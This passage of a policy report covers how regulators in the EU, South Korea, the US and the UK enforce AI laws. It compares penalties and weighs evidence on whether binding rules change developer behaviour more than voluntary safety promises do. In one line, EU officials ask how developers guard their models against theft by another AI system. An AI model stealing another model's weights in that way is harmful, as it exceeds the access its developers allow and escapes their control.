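For the systems it supervises, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Officials must first get a judge's permission where national law requires it. The office can charge a company that broke the rules for the cost of the investigation. If a company obstructs officials or ignores an order, the office can add a penalty for each day of delay of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Mondaq.

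The AI Act's articles on models contain no equivalent power to search premises. Officials could therefore inspect a developer's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot, but would have to request documents about the model behind it. In practice the two investigations may overlap, since the same engineers often work on both products, and the Omnibus appears to let officials use what they find for any purpose under the Act.

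National authorities supervise most other companies, including the software firm and the bank in the earlier example. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for a banned use, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving officials false information.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission has not named the companies.

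Many of the questions concerned copyright, including the public summary of training data. Developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by Euractiv, officials asked:

- how the developer protects its models and buildings, including against theft by another AI system
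- how much access it gives outside evaluators
- what it does about their safety recommendations
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

These questions cover more than whether the right documents exist. The third is meant to uncover whether a developer hired an outside evaluator and then ignored the findings.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The rules for models make no such distinction. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the developer "shall supply the information requested". Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title and that officials now expect developers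 to have their documents ready.

A request is only a preliminary step, and the European Commission still calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice, but its public tone has become sharper. On 11 September a spokesman told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, although legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those cases, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes. By 6 December the Commission had not announced a fine against any model developer.

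Four months without a fine is not unusual. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X that December and imposed the first fine under that law, €120 million, two years later. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million under the same law and Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to *European legal update* (Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, 2026). If AI cases take as long, the first fine on a model developer may not come before 2028, and the model concerned will probably be obsolete by then.

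### Too few officials

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers began, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people. On either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August, and it also has to evaluate models and read incident reports. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

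A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, which has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers may be particularly valuable because an employee who knows that a safety test went badly can direct officials to the relevant document.

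Many member states are further behind. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for the Act. Gao reported that only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. More may have followed since, but the delay already affects the bans and the transparency duties, which apply now. If a country has no working authority, a customer misled by a bank's chatbot there has nobody to complain to under the AI Act.

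### South Korea: an order first, then a small fine

If South Korea's science ministry suspects a breach of the AI Basic Act, it can demand documents or send officials to a company's offices to inspect its records. If the ministry confirms the breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. For most duties, including labelling and the safety of large models, a company risks a fine only if it disobeys that order. The ministry can fine a company without first issuing an order if the company fails to tell users in advance about its use of AI or to appoint a required local representative.

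South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A foreign company fined for disobeying an order may also have to appoint a representative, even if it would otherwise be too small to need one, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

South Korea has put most inspections and fines on hold since its AI law took effect. Well before that, at a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, an internet industry association asked for gradual regulation, and speakers objected to the ministry's investigative powers. The title of The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* gives the requested grace period as two to three years. *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in June the ministry told the new president's planning team it might suspend fines for some time.

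The ministry set a grace period of "at least" one year, so the earliest it could end is 22 January 2027. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign of a formal extension. The ministry can continue the grace period without one because it never set an end date.

Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the Basic Act's weakness is deliberate. That fits the ministry's stated aim of minimum regulation. South Korea has been tougher under other laws. In 2021 its privacy regulator fined the maker of the chatbot iLuda 103 million won for misusing personal data, more than three times the maximum fine under the Basic Act.

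### American attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce the laws on frontier models. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, for example if a developer does not report a critical incident or breaks its own published safety framework. Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The total depends on how courts count violations, because a developer that ignores its framework for six months may have committed one violation or many.

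Attorneys general can also use older consumer-protection law, which covers far more companies. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over sexualised images made with Grok, and within days demanded that the company stop producing them.

US federal law has no penalties specifically for model developers, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said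 that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios also reported that Anthropic expected that it might face significant costs and changes to how it designs models.

The FTC asked about some of the same subjects as the AI Office, but for a different purpose. EU officials want to know whether a developer managed its risks properly, while the FTC mainly has to show that a company misled people or treated them unfairly. A developer that promised little about safety may therefore be less likely to face FTC action.

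The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order that sets conditions, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Those conditions can be severe, as in 2021, when the FTC made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

The FTC's priorities can change with the administration. In December 2025 it cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the White House's AI action plan. Less than a year later it was demanding testimony from executives at the largest developers. Congress could make enforcement more predictable. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would create an AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*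 (Mills, 2026). The bill has not become law.

### Britain's strong regulators and powerless institute

Unlike AISI, Ofcom can fine a company that breaks the Online Safety Act up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to block a service in the UK. The data-protection regulator can fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI nudification site, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. But Ofcom can act only on the harms covered by the Online Safety Act, and the data-protection regulator can act only on the use of personal data. A developer that released a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons would probably break neither law. Proposals for a separate AI regulator are meant to fill this gap.

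### What one developer could owe

Suppose a developer had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year and failed to assess the risks of its most capable model. The EU maximum is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

because this is more than €15 million. In South Korea, assuming the Act's safety duties covered the model, the developer could owe about $20,000 for disobeying an order to carry out the assessment. The EU maximum is more than 30,000 times as high. It equals about 11 days of the developer's turnover, while the Korean maximum equals less than a minute.

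The table shows the maximum penalty this developer could face under each law. The laws penalise different conduct, so the table does not compare penalties for the same breach.

| Law | Maximum | For a turnover of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models | 3% or €15 million | €600 million |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion |
| EU AI Act, ignoring an AI Office order about the developer's own chatbot | 5% of average daily turnover, per day | About €2.7 million a day |
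| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won per violation | About $20,000 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK, Online Safety Act | 10% or £18 million | €2 billion |
| UK, data protection | 4% or £17.5 million | €800 million |
| UK, AISI | None | None |

Actual fines tend to be much lower than the maximum. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. By that estimate, the €890 million fine in July was less than 0.3% of Alphabet's turnover, while the law allows fines of up to 10%.

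### Do large fines work better than guidance?

A company that only counts money will weigh the cost of complying against the fine multiplied by the chance of getting one. Suppose a proper risk assessment costs the developer €5 million. If the fine would be the maximum of €600 million, complying saves money when the chance of being fined is above about 0.8%. If the likely fine is only a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to be above about 8%. If the fine is $20,000, skipping the assessment saves money even if the developer is certain to be caught.

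This is a strong argument against South Korea's maximum fine, at least for large companies. A small fine may even encourage breaches by making them look like something a company can pay for. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Although the study looked at parents rather than companies, a manager could reason in much the same way about a fine of 30 million won.

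The AI Office's staffing also matters to this calculation, because a fine of €600 million deters little if the office rarely discovers a breach. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories include the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, including fines, and to build the capacity to check what developers report about their compute and test results.

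Supporters of guidance reply that most companies want to obey the law and often fail because they do not understand it. South Korean firms cannot easily tell which systems are high-impact, and a large fine for guessing wrong would punish them for the law's vagueness. The British data-protection regulator had some success with a warning in October 2023, when it told Snap that the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI. Snap rewrote the assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine.

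But Snap knew that the regulator could have stopped it from processing users' data for the chatbot. Italy's privacy authority used a similar power when it restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Losing access to a market may worry a developer more than a fine that arrives years later. The AI Office's power to restrict a model could therefore matter more than its power to fine, although restricting a model would also hurt the many businesses that depend on it.

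Guidance suits new or unclear duties and companies that are trying to comply, but it works badly against a company that hides test results or decides that a breach is worth the fine. South Korea could keep its help desk and its practice of ordering corrections before imposing fines, and still link the maximum fine to turnover, as its privacy law already does. Start-ups would face little more risk than they do now, but large developers would risk more than $20,000 by ignoring an order.

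The end of South Korea's grace period will give researchers a chance to test whether small fines improve compliance. They could check a few hundred AI services for the required notices and labels shortly before fines begin, and again six months later. A sharp rise in compliance would suggest that even small fines matter. If compliance was already high before the fines, guidance was probably the main reason. Researchers should analyze large and small companies separately, since $20,000 is a serious sum only for the small ones.

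The most useful figures on EU enforcement would show how long each developer took to correct a problem after an informal dialogue, a formal request or a threatened fine, and how often the same problem recurred. The Omnibus already requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on the chatbots and other systems it supervises. If the Office also published anonymised figures on the cases it settled informally, outsiders could see whether companies change their conduct before officials threaten them or only afterwards.

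## Whether binding rules change what companies do more than voluntary ones

British and American officials count on developers to keep their promises because developers value their reputations and their access to government. EU legislators assumed that a company in a hurry to launch would put off anything it could skip without penalty. Researchers have tested these beliefs mostly by comparing what companies promised with what they published. The evidence suggests that companies disclose more documents under duties backed by fines than under voluntary promises, but it shows much less about whether their models became safer.

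### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration, such as attacking their own models to find flaws and developing ways to mark AI-made images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where eleven scored zero.

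A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and only one of the eight promises was about publishing. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some of the sixteen hardly develop models. The study also has no baseline from before the promises. The six top scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and may already have been doing most of what they promised.

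Wang and colleagues partly blame the White House, which set up no way to monitor the promises. The September 2026 accord has a similar gap, because its auditors report to each company's own board.

### The Seoul promises

The promises from the 2024 Seoul summit are easier to check, because one of them was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones it names, had not.

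The best evidence for voluntary promises is that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the days around the Paris summit. The deadline seems to have worked on them even though it carried no penalty. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But the EU's duties for model developers also began that year, and some companies may have been preparing for those.

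Publishing a framework does not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding, since even a company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored only 54%. The scores also measure documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework does badly. The more serious finding is that most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for decisions such as pausing development, so nobody can show that a company broke its promise.

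### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers more than documents. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Since the previous edition, in December 2025, only Meta's grade had risen, while four others had fallen. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. By then, California's law had been in force for five months, and the EU's duties had applied for ten months, though without fines.

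The grades are partly subjective because each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain some of the lower grades. Companies also get credit in the index for signing the EU Code and the Seoul promises, so it cannot fairly test whether signing makes a company safer.

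### Signing the EU Code

TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories of the EU's Code of Practice soon after it opened. The European Commission's list is now slightly shorter but still includes all the largest developers that signed. Meta called the Code too restrictive, and xAI described the parts it rejected as "overreach".

The Code is less voluntary than the Seoul promises, because a developer that refuses to sign it must still obey the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

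Signatories are only slightly more open than other developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found a small difference, mostly in what companies disclose about how people use their models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models and gave signatories' models an average score of 27.6 and the others 26.3. The others scored higher on training data and computing, probably because more of them were open-weight. Neither comparison tests the effect of binding law, since the Act binds both groups.

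### One duty, before and after fines

The public summary of training data offers a better test because only the penalty changed, not the duty. Developers have had to publish a summary for each new general-purpose model since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later.

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish a summary of training content began. That December, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that none of GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models had a meaningful summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found summaries from four smaller developers, including the Swiss AI Initiative, as well as a Microsoft document that resembled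 one. Tech Policy Press suspected that the large companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

The summaries began to appear as the fines approached. By July, Maynard had found summaries from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Five days after the fines became possible, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reported 39 summaries assessed and 20 missing. By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and included all six large developers that had published nothing in January.

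Fines are probably only part of the explanation. The Commission published the official form only nine days before the duty began, and in January Google and OpenAI said they were still working out what it required. But the form is six pages long, and much smaller organisations had filled it in.

Compliance is still far from complete. The list names 46 models for which the Lab could not find a summary. It found summaries for about 63% of models, down slightly from 66% in August. Some of the 46 may be covered by a related model's summary, because Google, for example, uses one document for a whole model family.

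Most of the large developers' summaries get about a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades treat optional answers as compulsory, so a C does not prove that a company broke the law. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the specific websites it copied from, although the form asks for them. The summaries therefore do little to help a newspaper find out whether a company used its articles. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise complied with California's separate law on training data by giving general descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

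The table combines the Future of Life Institute's records from June 2026 with the AI Accountability Lab's list from early December.

| Developer | EU Code | Seoul promises | Safety framework published | G7 report filed | EU training-data summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | Yes | Some models |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | Yes | Some models |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes | Yes | Some models |
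| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | No | Some models |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Yes | No | Both listed models |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Yes | No | All three listed models |
| Z.ai | No public position | Signed | No | No | None listed |
| DeepSeek | No public position | Not signed | No | No | One model |
| Alibaba | No public position | Not signed | No | No | None listed |

The most telling case is Mistral, which never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul but did publish summaries that EU law requires. Meta refused to sign the Code but still published summaries, which suggests that the Act influences it more than signing the Code would have. These are only two companies, though, and a summary is much easier to write than a safety framework.

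### Longer frameworks, weaker promises

As the European and American deadlines approached, several developers published fuller safety frameworks, but these were not necessarily stricter. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions and found that 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The same revisions added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 framework.

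In their own announcements and change lists, the developers clearly identified 36% of these changes, hinted at another 34% and left out the rest. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI left this change off its list.

California's law gives developers a reason to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking their own frameworks. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced some of its commitments, including on when it would consider pausing, with recommendations for the whole industry. But Zhu's figures do not show a general rush to weaken promises after the law. The share of weakened commitments was 78% in revisions before 2026 and 72% in later ones. Competition is at least as plausible a cause of the weakening, since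 some companies now make their promises depend on what their rivals do.

These figures are based on few revisions, and Zhu was the only human who coded the revisions. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

Some passages in company policies clearly come from the law. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework, and its section on updates follows California's wording almost exactly. Meta, which refused the EU Code, promises to send authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, as California requires. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The EU and California already required it to report some such incidents.

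It is harder to tell whether model reports have changed, because the public sees at most a summary of them.

### What would isolate the effect of a law

A change that follows a law may have other causes, such as bad publicity or a more dangerous generation of models. A fair test would compare something the law requires with something similar that it doesn't. Suppose the share of new models with a public training-data summary, which the EU requires, rose from 10% to 65%, while the share with published energy figures, which the EU does not require developers to make public, rose from 10% to 20%. The general trend towards openness would account for about 10 points of the 55-point rise in summaries, and the law for up to 45.

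Researchers could also compare models released shortly before and after 2 August 2025, because the older ones have until August 2027 to comply. For safety frameworks, they could compare developers just above and just below California's revenue threshold of $500 million, though there are few of either. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* records what more than a dozen companies had already published on each safety measure in a draft of the Code, which would help with a baseline.

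Safety is much harder to test this way. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so if a European rule makes a model safer, Americans get the safer model too, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers may have to settle for tracking specific practices over time, such as how many weeks of outside testing a model gets before release.

### Products that reached Europe late

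Companies have repeatedly launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, but the best-known cases have little to do with the AI Act:

- Google's chatbot Bard arrived in July 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. They reached European iPhones the following spring.
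- Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text in July 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.
- OpenAI's video generator Sora launched in December 2024 without the EU or the UK and reached both about eleven weeks later.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) links Meta's decision to the AI Act, but Meta's main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators, over training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. All four cases also happened before the Act's duties for model developers began.

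The UK is a useful comparison because it has similar privacy law but no AI Act. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that the share of releases delayed or withheld was only four percentage points higher in the EU than in the UK. If the EU's share would have matched the UK's without the Act, the Act could explain at most those four points, and the EU's competition rules probably account for some of them.

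A country can also delay a model without having an AI statute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A company's claim that rules delayed its product is weak evidence by itself. A company that wants looser rules gains from blaming them, even if the product needed more work or computing capacity. The claim would be more convincing if the company named the duty it could not meet and released the product soon after that duty changed.

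### What compliance costs

Estimates of the AI Act's costs are old and differ widely. In 2021 the European Commission put the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures objected that the think tank assumed companies did none of the required work, although many already did some.

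Both estimates came before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models, so neither includes the cost of a safety framework or a model report. They are also predictions, and nobody can measure the cost of the high-risk duties until they start in December 2027.

South Korean businesses have given opinions but no figures. In *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026), an executive at a South Korean AI company said that exporters' compliance burden would inevitably grow, but that the rules could also make the country's AI more trusted. Better evidence would come from company records of staff hours, outside fees and delays that separate new work from what companies did before. This separation matters most for the largest developers, which already ran many of the tests in the Code.

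### One framework for several governments

Developers can use much of the same work to comply with several governments' rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the main sets of frontier AI rules all call for developers to assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and publish a plan, though the rules differ in what they govern. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one document could draw on both the EU Code and California's law. Anthropic's compliance framework already covers incident reporting under both.

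But companies do not use a single set of documents worldwide. Anthropic keeps its older voluntary policy alongside the compliance framework and has moved some commitments on security audits from the policy to the framework, so someone who reads only the policy could think Anthropic had dropped them. OpenAI put its EU training-data summaries on a help page about the AI Act instead of with its other documents about the models.

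Governments also borrow from one another. Choi Kyoungjin, the law professor who criticised South Korea's vague definitions, told 이 and 남 that his government might consult the EU's criteria when it revises its rules on deepfakes and high-impact AI. Such borrowing would make it easier for a company to reuse its documents.

### Standards, institutes and the G7

The main international arrangements create no legal duties for developers, but they can make companies easier to compare. In February 2025, the G7 countries launched a reporting framework in which developers answer questions on seven areas of safety and governance. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Six of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index are based in G7 countries. Of these six, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had filed reports by June 2026, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

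Britain's AISI also belongs to an international network of government institutes, with members in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), AISI lets invited foreign partners run standardised tests on its platform. If institutes trusted one another's results, a developer would not need to repeat the same test in each country. But the network cannot order a developer to hand over a model, and each institute has only the access that its own country's law or agreements give it.

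International standards can become binding through contracts. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and independent auditors can certify companies that follow it. Certification does not bring the EU's presumption of conformity, but a bank could still require it in a contract with the firm that supplies its chatbot. The firm would then have to follow the standard, but its duty would be to the bank, not to a government.
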